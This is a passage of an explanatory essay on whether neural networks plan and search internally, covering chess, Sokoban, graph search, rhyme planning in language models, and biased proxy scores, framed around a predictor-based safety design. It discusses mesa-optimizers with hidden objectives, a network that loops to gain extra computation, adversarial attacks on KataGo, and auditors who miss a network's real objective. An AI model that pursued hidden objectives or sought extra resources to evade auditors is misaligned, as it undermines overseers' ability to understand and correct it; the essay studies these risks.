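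It is less certain that look-ahead produced the correct answers in the intermediate layers. The researchers took forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the network still ranked the correct move first one layer before the end. Cutting the key attention weight in layer 12 removed the move from first place in only 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, other routes or heuristics must also have supported the move.

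Lin and colleagues describe a simpler failure in the newer network. White could give checkmate immediately with the queen, which even a very shallow tree search would have found. The network gave the queen move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing a white pawn that had no part in the checkmate raised the queen move's probability to 91.7%. They traced the error to features that overestimated White's need to defend.

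An inference network could fail in the same way, by computing an accurate probability in its middle layers and then replacing it with the answer from a rule of thumb that is usually right. It would not need a hidden goal to do this. An auditor who found a sound inference procedure inside the network could not assume that the network's answers came from that procedure.

### How much of the engine's strength the networks capture

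In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on evaluations from Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that relies on search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion labels and used the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. Given a position and a move, the network predicts Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for every legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction.

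| Network | Rating alone | Rating with search | Puzzles solved alone | Puzzles solved with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero policy | 1777 | 2470 | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Leela policy | 2292 | 2858 | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Largest transformer trained on Stockfish | 2299 | 2711 (Stockfish itself) | 95.4% | 99.8% |

The ratings come from a tournament between the programs. A lead of 400 points means the stronger player scores about 91%, so each network alone is far weaker than the system with search. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the rows are not strictly comparable, because the programs differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they receive.

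Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in the transformer's training data, so it can't have memorized most of the solutions. High accuracy alone can't confirm that it looks ahead, but Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to, as Leela did, since the two are similar in architecture and strength.

Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a smaller transformer while keeping the number of parameters the same. It solved 55% of puzzles with two layers, 41% with four, 80% with eight, 81% with sixteen and 80% with thirty-two. The large gain up to eight layers is weak evidence of a calculation that takes several steps. If the network searched one step further with each layer, one might expect the gains to continue, but the deeper networks also had narrower layers, which could have cancelled out any further gains.

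### Reachable sets in place of routes

Chess is too complex for anyone to trace the whole calculation. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) uses a simpler task. The network receives a list of one-way links between points, a starting point and a goal, and must output the next point on a route to the goal. Finding a proof from rules of the form "if A, then B" is the same problem.

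Performance depended heavily on the training examples. In randomly generated graphs the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a network trained on such graphs did poorly when it had to look five steps ahead. The researchers then built a training set with equal numbers of short and long searches and no useful shortcuts. A six-layer network trained on this set was almost always right on graphs of up to 41 points.

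They changed individual attention weights and inputs to work out which operations affected the answer. For every point, the network stores a set of other points reachable from it. If point 3 is in point 1's set and point 5 is in point 3's set, the next layer can add 5 to point 1's set. Merging sets this way for all points at once can double the range at each layer, as in the looped construction for towns on a map. Again, the network never lists or ranks routes. This method accounted for almost all the examples they analysed, and they did not find it in an untrained network.

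The learned version was less efficient than the ideal one because many merges did not use the largest sets available. A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps also worked on searches of 13 and 14 steps, but not on longer ones.

Larger graphs were much harder to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 different random starts on 236 million examples each, and the share that mastered the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of 31 points, larger networks made early progress faster but did not reliably need fewer examples to master the task. Networks that wrote out the search needed only three or four layers, but larger graphs remained difficult, and using bigger networks again did not solve the problem.

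### What depth allows and what training finds

In November 2026, Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, reported results that at first seem to contradict this. They study depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches a dead end, then returns to the last point with an unexplored branch. The transformer writes down each point it visits. With k layers, where k is at least three, it can also check before each step whether any unvisited neighbour leads to the goal within a total of

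L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. This gives a horizon of two steps with three layers, nine with six and 129 with ten. The first layer organizes the list of links and the second collects each point's neighbours. Each further layer doubles the range, except the last, which chooses the next point. The check gives only a yes or no for each neighbour, so the transformer may not take the shortest route, and Ma and Sojoudi do not claim that the whole search becomes exponentially faster.

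The formula describes weights the researchers constructed by hand. Their theorem about training covers a different network, with two layers and no extended look-ahead. They fixed the first layer and part of the second, started the remaining weights from specially chosen values, and trained on relabelled copies of a single written search. Under an idealized form of gradient descent, the network learns to carry out depth-first search on every graph with the same number of points.

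The two papers agree about what depth makes possible, since both describe layers that can double the range. The main difference is that the networks in the 2024 experiments started from random weights and had to learn the whole method, while Ma and Sojoudi supplied most of it. The tasks also differ in difficulty. A written depth-first search can move to any unvisited neighbour because it can back out of a dead end later, but a network trained only on answers has to identify the right branch in one pass.

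The 2024 failures therefore seem to be due more to training than to insufficient depth. Suitable weights exist for graphs of that size, but gradient descent rarely found them in the training allowed. Saparov and colleagues suggest that looped layers or a curriculum that starts with easier graphs might help.

### Training on answers or on written searches

Engineers can also train the network on the steps of the search. *Beyond A∗* (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) did this with A∗ (pronounced "A star"), a standard route-finding algorithm. A∗ keeps a list of places to explore, scores each by the distance travelled so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining, and explores the one with the lowest total. The researchers turned every step into text. Some transformers learned to write the whole search followed by the route, and others learned to write only the route.

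On mazes, the networks trained on full searches did much better than those trained only on routes when there were 100,000 training examples or fewer. Even a search-trained network with 15 million parameters beat a route-only network with 175 million. The gap grew with maze size. Given enough varied examples, the route-only networks learned to find shortest routes too. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a route-only network with 757 million parameters found the best solution 92.2% of the time, about as often as a search-trained network with 175 million (93.2%).

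*Beyond A∗* then used the network's own output to shorten its searches. For each training puzzle, the researchers sampled 32 written searches, kept the shortest one that ended in a best solution if it was shorter than the original, and trained the network again. After three rounds, the network, now called Searchformer, had gone from copying A∗'s searches step by step to writing searches that were on average 26.8% shorter. It found the best solution to 93.7% of new puzzles.

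A similar result comes from Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) compared a language model trained on 500,000 ideal solutions with one trained on searches full of mistakes and dead ends. Only 285,000 of those searches reached the target, but the model trained on them solved more problems than the one trained on ideal solutions.

These comparisons do not prove that the networks benefit from the content of the search, because writing out a search also gives the network many more forward passes before it answers. The A∗ searches made the outputs 10 to 100 times longer. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which researchers trained maze-solving transformers on searches swapped between problems. Accuracy stayed high when all the searches were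 swapped and fell only when correct searches were mixed with swapped ones. Further training that improved the solutions did not necessarily make the written searches more valid.

This is a concern for any design that relies on readable reasoning, including the Explainer in Scientist AI, because written steps can improve an answer without being the steps that produced it. The Predictor's check on the Explainer's statements could catch false steps but would not guarantee that those steps produced the answer.

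### From best moves to probabilities

The chess studies show that training on answers alone can produce look-ahead. They give no reason to expect that the network copies the teacher's tree search, and the forgotten puzzles show that look-ahead may not determine the output.

They also partly test the claim that predicting planners requires planning. Leela's policy learned to predict the choices of a tree search, which is a planner, and came to represent future moves along the winning line. This supports the critics' view that learning to predict can build some of the machinery of planning. It doesn't show that the network has a goal outside the position it receives, because look-ahead helps it predict the search's choices, and that is enough to explain why training favoured it.

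Chess probably makes look-ahead easier to learn than most inference problems do. Every future move lands on one of 64 squares, and the network already has a separate internal state for each square where it can store information about that square. When the Predictor is asked about the cause of a disease, it has no ready-made place to store information about each possible explanation.

A chess player also needs only the best move, so a network can ignore weak alternatives and still play nearly as well. Ignoring the less likely explanations can make an inference network's answer much less accurate. In the pump example, considering only the most likely fault gave a restart probability of 0.2 instead of 0.45.

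## Planning inside networks trained by reward or on text

Leela's policy learned to plan, to the extent that it does, by predicting the choices of a search. Language models and networks trained by reinforcement learning have learned something similar without a search to imitate. Reinforcement learning rewards a network for outcomes and strengthens whatever computation leads to better ones. Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) using log loss, which is also used to train PFNs. Next-token prediction is much closer to posterior approximation than reinforcement learning is, because an ideal predictor averages over everything the writer might be about to say.

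### A network that pushes boxes

In Sokoban, a player moves around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level becomes unsolvable. A typical solution takes about 30 moves, and one wrong push early on can make it impossible.

Most of the evidence comes from a recurrent network design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network applies its three layers three times before each move, for nine sequential steps, and carries its internal state from one move to the next. It has no built-in model of the game or search procedure. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a version with 1.29 million parameters (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). It earned 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target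 and 0.1 for every move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used simple classifiers to look for plans inside such a network. For each square, one classifier predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both did far better when given the network's activations than when given the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

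To find out whether the network uses these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network takes by default, and a long one. They then edited its internal state so that it represented the short route as unused and the long route as the one to start on. They counted an edit as successful if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size in random directions.

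| Layer edited | Player takes long route | Random edits | Box takes long route | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 2024 study ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. A classifier predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Editing the state to favour a particular new direction for a box worked 49.3% of the time. In 82.5% of cases, the edit worked for at least one of the three alternative directions. The edits mostly failed when the new move would have trapped the box.

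### Buying time to think

Bush and colleagues held the player still for five moves at the start of each level, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, its internal plan predicted its later actions increasingly well. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. On levels that the network could solve only with this extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

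The network also gains time to plan by sometimes walking in a loop that returns it to where it started without touching a box, although every step loses 0.1 points. Its plans were worse at the start of these loops than at comparable moments elsewhere, and they improved faster during the loops. Forcing the network to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early loops. New versions trained with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty replaced many of the loops with waiting.

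This is metareasoning learned from reward. A four-step loop loses 0.4 points, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the 10-point bonus by more than four percentage points. The loop is also a harmless example of a system acting on its environment to get more computation, a behavior that Hubinger, Jermyn and their co-authors worry about in predictors. The network learned to loop because its steps affect its later rewards, and consequence-invariant training removes that link.

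### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network's internal state consists of 96 channels, each a grid that matches the board. The values in 59 of them, called path channels, represent parts of routes. A high value on one square of a "box right" channel means the player will push a box on that square to the right.

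The researchers erased what the path channels carried over from earlier steps, and the success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the rate by 41.3%.

Filters start a route by marking squares next to boxes and targets. Small sets of weights called extension kernels then copy each mark to the neighbouring square, so routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. Separate, weaker kernels let a route turn. Walls produce negative values, which the extension kernels carry back along a blocked route, erasing it and letting another branch grow. Where two routes conflict at a square, the channels for different directions suppress one another and the stronger one remains.

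Changing individual parts had the expected effects. Forcing the value at a wall to be positive made the network try to send a box through the wall. Cutting the connections between two competing directions left both routes active. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards and failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, because the marks faded along long routes. Multiplying the kernel weights by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 × 25. Four other networks, trained from different random starts, developed similar channels and kernels.

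Unlike the transformers that merged sets of reachable points, this network represents routes, discards some and chooses between others.

### Whether it is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude in the 2025 paper that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. They take its objective to be the strength of the values in the path channels. Targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it, and the network selects the strongest route, much as if it were comparing the expected reward of each.

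However, these values leave out the reward's penalty for each step, and nothing in the path channels represents it. Pushing a box six squares further takes at least six more steps, so the longer route should score at least 0.6 points lower. The network still usually takes the shorter route, because routes grow at about the same speed and the shorter one is complete first, then suppresses the longer one.

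The researchers confirmed this with a level that had one route of 7 squares and another of 13. When they set the internal state so that each route was two squares from completion, the network chose the longer one. When they left three squares to fill on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one. The network therefore prefers short routes because of the dynamics of the process, without explicitly scoring length.

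Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires both an internal search and an internal objective. The network comes fairly close to searching. It arguably represents part of an objective, namely whether a route gets a box to a target, but not how many steps the route takes. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. The later discovery of competing routes makes search more plausible, but the researchers did not find a separate score for whole plans. The network clearly plans, but it is a mesa-optimizer only if a partly explicit objective is enough.

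An auditor who looked for the network's objective by searching for a representation of route length would find nothing, although the network's behaviour shows a strong preference about length. An inference network might likewise favour an explanation that takes fewer layers to assemble, because it is ready first.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by training a more readable network to imitate part of its computation. When given the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", Claude wrote a second line comparing his hunger to a starving rabbit.

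Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words before it. The "rabbit" features also helped produce "like", the word that sets up the comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for a word they chose, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

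The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Keeping two candidate words active at once looks like a small internal search, but the experiments don't show that the model drafts whole lines and compares them. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku with reinforcement learning after training it on text, so this result can't establish that log loss alone produces planning.

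### Preparing for later words

Log loss scores one word at a time, but it can still reward preparation for later words. Later positions in a transformer use the internal states of earlier ones, so training on a later word's error also adjusts the earlier computation. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls preparation learned this way "pre-caching". The alternative is "breadcrumbs", where the information that helps predict the next word also happens to be useful later.

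The paper tests this by training models so that the computation at each position learns only from its own next word. If pre-caching matters, these models should do worse. The results showed little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2, an early and small language model, but it became more important in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs account for the later model Gemma 2. Features that developed through pre-caching contributed less to predicting words several places ahead than features that directly helped predict the next word.

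The task also matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that on text generated by a simple grammar, a model's internal states mostly carry information about the next few tokens. On path-finding problems, they carry a good deal of information about much later tokens, even when the model was trained only to predict the next token. This is the most direct sign that a prediction loss can favour preparation when a task requires it, but it shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

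### How planning changes with scale

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if an internal representation of a future word both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words before it. The simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model has to anticipate the noun to choose between "a" and "an".

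The tests covered the Qwen-3 family, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. Strengthening them corrected many of the mid-sized models' errors.

Couplets gave weaker results. Editing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the 14-billion-parameter model end the second line on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The edit also changed the earlier words of the second line, but those changes did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. The model mostly began the second line without a plan and retrieved the rhyme from the first line as the second neared its end.

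Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more positive about planning in *What's the plan?*. In 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, they edited the internal state at one position near the end of a couplet's first line, and the rhyme changed in every model. In Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, for example, the edit changed a line ending in "true joy will sing" to one ending in "a golden light". They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked each model to complete what remained. The models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line were already leading towards it.

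A model can respond to an edited rhyme in the first line without planning, by looking back at that line only when it needs a rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguished this from planning by swapping internal states between couplets with different rhymes, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break after it. A simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from the state at the line break, and it was more accurate for larger models in all three model families. But only Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters used that information. Swapping its state at the line break produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. The same swap had almost no effect in Qwen-3 models of up to 32 billion parameters or Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion, which kept relying on the rhyme word itself.

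Larger models thus tend to plan more, but the design or training of the model family also matters. All of these models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may plan more.

### Separating reward from prediction in language models

Developers release many models in both a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow instructions, often partly by reinforcement learning. Comparing the two versions comes closest to testing how text prediction and reward differ in their effects on planning.

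Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in both base and tuned models, with higher scores in the tuned ones. The two models that responded most strongly to edits at the line break, from the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 families, did so in their base versions too. Training on text can therefore produce this mechanism without any later reward. Hanna and Ameisen found that tuning had more mixed effects. Base Qwen-3 models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", while tuned ones were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" in counting problems. They attribute the difference mainly to how closely each task resembles the training data.

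They also suggest why reward might add pressure to plan. In training on text, the model always predicts the next word from the writer's actual words. If it fails to predict "an", it still sees "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so the mistake doesn't carry forward. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own words, so a bad choice stays in the text and affects what follows. Tuning changes too many things at once for these comparisons to confirm the explanation.

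### A belief about someone else's plan

Planning features in a text predictor may represent what the writer intends. Suppose that in the example about financial records, 60% of writers would go on to write "accountant", 30% "bookkeeper" and 10% "auditor", so the correct probability of "an" is 0.7. A model that ignored the noun and used a general frequency of 0.15 for "an" would have an expected loss of 1.38 nats on this word, compared with 0.61 for a model that assigned the correct probability. The noun is a hidden variable, like the fault in the pump example.

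When the model generates text, its output replaces the writer's, so its expectation about upcoming words also works as a plan. If this expectation is a belief, it should still change when the evidence does. Hanna and Ameisen in effect tested this by forcing a wrong verb into the counting problems. The small models still gave the correct number. After a wrong "is", the larger ones tended to write "1", which fits the verb but not the arithmetic. They were revising their expectation to fit the text so far, as a predictor would. After a wrong article, however, models sometimes still produced the original noun.

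An inference network that returns a single probability never has to continue from its own output. If it represents a plan, such as a negotiator's, it does so as part of answering a question. The Explainer is more likely to develop planning of its own, because later steps build on the statements it proposes. Training would favor such planning more strongly if engineers rewarded the Explainer for the quality of the final answer.

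The Sokoban network is near the other end of the ranking of training signals by dependence on outcomes, so its goal-directed behaviour is weak evidence about predictors. Its internal mechanism is more relevant, because Hubinger and colleagues noted that gradient descent might never assemble a search whose parts help only in combination. In this network, the mechanism for choosing between routes formed within the first 1% of training. One likely reason is that the parts are useful separately, because extending a route by one square helps on easy levels even before the network can back out of dead ends. The design also helped, since the network's internal grids match the board and its layers repeat, but an inference network may have neither advantage.

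Lehnert and colleagues' route-only transformer showed that prediction can also teach the skill, but the model's accuracy on Sokoban doesn't reveal how it found its solutions. Researchers could learn more by training the recurrent network on the same levels with log loss to predict only the probability that a level is still solvable. If path channels and extension kernels appeared, that would show that planning machinery can develop without reward for outcomes. If they did not appear and the network still predicted well, it would have found a more direct method.

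## When the score used inside a search departs from the posterior

The Sokoban network chooses between routes using a score that ignores the number of steps. An inference network that searches would probably also use an imperfect score, because computing the exact posterior would take more computation than it has available.

Ranking candidates exactly requires multiplying prior by likelihood for each one. For the noisy lamp, we can compute the likelihood just by counting matches. Real theories are harder to score because they leave many variables unspecified. Bengio and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper that the likelihood of the data under such a theory involves an average over those variables, so the inference machine has to approximate it.

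With a fixed amount of computation, a network that searches more candidates must score each one more crudely. The network in the earlier example could use a million operations on each of 5,000 candidates, but only 5,000 operations on each of a million candidates.

Several cheap proxies would agree with the posterior most of the time:

| Proxy | Why it usually helps | How it could mislead the mechanic's network |
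|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | The prior favours short theories | Two faults together may explain the symptoms better than one |
| Fit to salient data | Striking evidence is often informative | A loud grinding noise may outweigh a dull pressure reading that rules out the bearing |
| Coherence | True statements fit together | Each added detail can make a story more convincing but less probable |
| Ease of evaluation | The network can check more theories | It may pass over a fault whose effects only a long simulation would reveal |

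### One good hypothesis among a million rivals

Suppose each candidate hypothesis has a log score, the natural logarithm of prior times likelihood. One good hypothesis has a true log score of −10, and every rival has −30. The good hypothesis is then about 500 million times as probable as any single rival. Even with a million rivals, it has 99.8% of the posterior probability.

The search has only a proxy score, which adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 to each true score. Most rivals still score near −30, but the largest of 1,000 such errors averages about 16, and the largest of a million averages about 24.

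| Rivals | Apparent score of the best rival | Chance that a rival ranks first | True posterior of the good hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −14 | 24% | Over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | −11 | 44% | Over 99.99% |
| 100,000 | −8 | 65% | 99.98% |
| 1,000,000 | −6 | 80% | 99.8% |

With 1,000 rivals, the good hypothesis usually gets the highest score, and when it doesn't, the main reason is an error that lowered its score. With a million, at least one rival typically scores higher, even if the good hypothesis's score is exactly right.

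Here, the good hypothesis was on the list from the start, so adding candidates could only do harm. A real search often has to consider many candidates to find the good hypothesis, and the best number to consider then depends on how accurate the score is.

### Picking the best and averaging

Picking the single highest-scoring candidate can give the wrong answer even when the scores are exact. Suppose a thousand slightly different versions of a bearing fault split 90% of the posterior equally, and one version of a sensor fault has the other 10%. The restart probability is 0.2 under a bearing fault and 0.6 under the sensor fault. The sensor fault ranks first because each bearing version has only 0.09%, so a search that picks the top candidate gives a restart probability of 0.6. Averaging over all the candidates gives the correct value, 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24.

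*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) describes an extreme version in text generation. Suppose a scientific paper could have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, but one training example in a trillion is one of ten bad ones. A perfectly trained model has to give a bad abstract the highest probability, even though sampling from it would produce a bad one only once in a trillion draws.

Averaging gives much less protection against errors in the scores themselves. The weights in an average are exponentials of the log scores, so an error of +5 multiplies a candidate's weight by about 150, while an error of −5 divides it by 150. The increases outweigh the decreases, and in the example with a million rivals, the errors multiply a rival's weight by about 270,000 on average. If the good hypothesis has no error in its own score, the rivals together typically receive over 99% of the weight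 instead of the correct 0.2%. The average may still be less confident than the top candidate's answer if the overrated rivals disagree about the query.

Combining several scores helps if their errors are independent. The mean of four such proxies has an error of 2.5, so the best of a million rivals scores about −18, and the good hypothesis scores highest more than 99% of the time. If the errors of any two proxies have a correlation of 0.5, the best rival scores about −11, almost level with the good hypothesis. Scores computed by one network depend on many of the same weights, so their errors could easily be correlated.

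One machine translation method generates many translations and chooses the one with the highest expected score under a learned quality metric. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared metric scores for the chosen translations with human ratings. The metric used to choose the translations overestimated their quality, and so did other neural metrics, which suggests that the metrics share some errors. Human raters still gave higher scores to translations chosen with a combination of metrics than to those chosen with a single metric.

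### Cheap theories and false treasures

Errors can also favour less detailed theories as a class. Bengio and colleagues point out that a detailed theory may give high probability to only a few configurations of the variables. A network with limited computation may miss those configurations and so underestimate the likelihood of the data, which lowers the posterior it assigns to the theory.

For example, suppose a detailed theory of the pump has 1,000 equally likely hidden settings, and the observed vibration record is certain under five of them and impossible under the rest. The theory's likelihood is 0.005. A vague rival theory has a likelihood of 0.001, which the network can compute without search. With equal priors, the detailed theory has a posterior probability of 83%. A network that checks 100 settings at random will miss all five about 59% of the time and then give the detailed theory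 almost no probability. When the network does find one, it overestimates the likelihood, so its likelihood estimates are right on average but usually too low.

*Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) shows a similar bias in a small regression problem. The method sets the prior's standard deviation by maximizing a lower bound on the log probability of the data. This bound is closer to the true log probability for some standard deviations than for others. An approximation flexible enough to represent the true posterior recovered the correct standard deviation of 0.155. A less compute-intensive one, which ignored correlations between the model's weights, gave 0.092.

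Bengio and colleagues see some benefit in this bias, since it also works against theories that include computation the data don't require. They connect this to their hope that Scientist AI will reject theories with hidden agendas. But some real hazards arise through long chains of events that take a lot of computation to evaluate. A network that underrated all theories requiring this much computation would underestimate those hazards at the same time.

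Their paper also warns about optimizing against an overconfident world model. If training settles on a single explanation, a search for good policies can find "false treasures", which exist in the model but not in reality. The more policies the search tries, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a rare error. Their main remedy is to average over theories, and the wider safety margins described earlier are meant to cover errors in the network's own approximation.

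Subtracting a margin from each score changes the ranking only if the margins differ between candidates. In the worked example, every score has the same expected error, so the margins would be equal and the same rival would stay in first place. To set different margins, the network would need information about which scores are unreliable.

### Whether training removes the proxy

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and their co-authors consider a model that pursues a proxy such as grammatical correctness. They find such a model plausible early in training but expect further training to remove the proxy, because a model that pursues it eventually predicts worse than one that aims at prediction itself.

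Their argument relies on prediction being a simple goal for a network that already models the world. The goal of satisfying human preferences takes much more information to specify, so a proxy for it could persist while the model's other abilities improve. But they add that the model also has to represent how its data were collected, and it could learn a rule for this that works in training but generalizes badly.

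This is a good reason to expect training to correct a proxy that often gives wrong answers, but a weaker reason to expect an accurate score for every candidate. A goal can be simple to state but hard to evaluate. In chess, for example, checkmate is easy to define, but most positions are hard to judge. Even a network that aimed only at accurate prediction would need to choose, with little computation, which explanations to examine.

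Training also corrects the score only for the amount of search used during training. Suppose training reduces the error in the worked example from 5 to 3. With 1,000 rivals, the search then fails less than 0.1% of the time, so further training has little loss left to remove. If engineers later let the same network compare a million rivals, the failure rate rises to about 4%.

### Rare positions in Go

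Go is a stringent test because winning is also simple to define and the best programs have trained on it extensively. KataGo, a leading open-source program, combines a network with a tree search, as Leela does in chess. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to exploit it. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

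In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these attacks, KataGo's developer suggested that the network judges ring-shaped groups poorly because too few of them appear when KataGo plays itself. Another attack exploits a rule against repeating earlier positions. The choice between versions of this rule is irrelevant in at least 99.9% of positions. The network receives the version as an input, but its predictions don't change with the version in the positions that the attack exploits.

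The developer responded to the first attack by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from ring-shaped positions. The original opponent then almost stopped winning, but *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that a new opponent, trained to use a variant of the same attack, beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games. After a KataGo network went through nine rounds of attack and defence, another new opponent won 81% of games against it at a moderate search setting. Training that opponent took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. A third defence, replacing the network with a transformer, also failed.

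KataGo has since adopted transformers in its main networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Given the earlier result, the new architecture alone may not remove the weakness.

These results are evidence against the idea that more training on a simple goal reliably removes proxies. But the attackers searched for positions where the defender played worst, which ordinary queries would not do. A search inside a predictor exploits errors in its score in a similar but milder way, because it selects candidates that the score rates too highly.

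The form of the training data may also affect how reliable a score is in unfamiliar situations. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested chess sequence models against adversaries that tried to make them fail. Models trained on full probability distributions over moves were harder to attack than models trained on single next moves, and their games against weaker adversaries lasted up to nearly three times as long. PFN training is closer to training on single moves, since each simulated case supplies one sampled answer, although the simulator can produce unlimited cases.

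### Searching harder than in training

A translation model learns to predict one word at a time, and engineers then use its probabilities to search for a whole sentence. The usual method, beam search, keeps only a few partial translations at each step. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) wrote an exact search that always finds the model's most probable translation. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations.

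| Search | BLEU | Missed the model's top translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best next word at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The model gave an empty translation the highest score for more than half of the sentences. Beam search worked well only because it usually failed to find the highest-scoring translation. When the researchers restricted exact search to translations as long as the human one, it slightly outperformed beam search on the sentences they could test. The score was therefore reasonable for comparing translations of the right length but unreliable for comparing translations of different lengths.

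Yoshida and colleagues later found that an empty response was also the most probable one for 70.7% of prompts to LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and for 16% and 7.7% of prompts to two versions fine-tuned on complete responses. However, by the argument about scientific abstracts, even a perfect model can rank an empty response first when the probability of a good response is spread over a huge number of wordings. Some of the failure therefore comes from choosing the single most probable response, rather than from bad scores. Training can help with the rest. *Jam or Cream First?* (2022) reports that a different training loss reduced both the number of failed searches and the mismatch between the most probable translation and an adequate one, though the setting that achieved this did not always produce the best translations.

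In Go, by contrast, more search helped KataGo. Wang and colleagues' opponent won 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. Extra search in Go can reach the capture, where exact rules replace the network's judgement. Exact search in translation has no such check, because the only score available is the model's own.

An inference network may or may not be able to check what its search finds. It can check a proof against the rules of logic, and it can compare each lamp rule with the data. But when it searches for the cause of a new disease, it may have only its own estimate of how plausible each cause is, and then extra computation could make the answer worse.

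### A biased score and a goal

None of these scores needs to include a preference about the world. Suppose a network gives too little weight to the bearing fault because evaluating it takes a lot of computation. The network might then give a restart probability of 0.6 instead of the correct 0.45. The error comes from how the network ranks explanations, and it would be the same whether the mechanic planned to repair the pump or scrap it.

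Such errors can still do harm if people act on them or a guardrail uses them. A biased score can also push thousands of answers in the same direction, and the sparsity bound of Bengio and colleagues is weakest for such shared errors.

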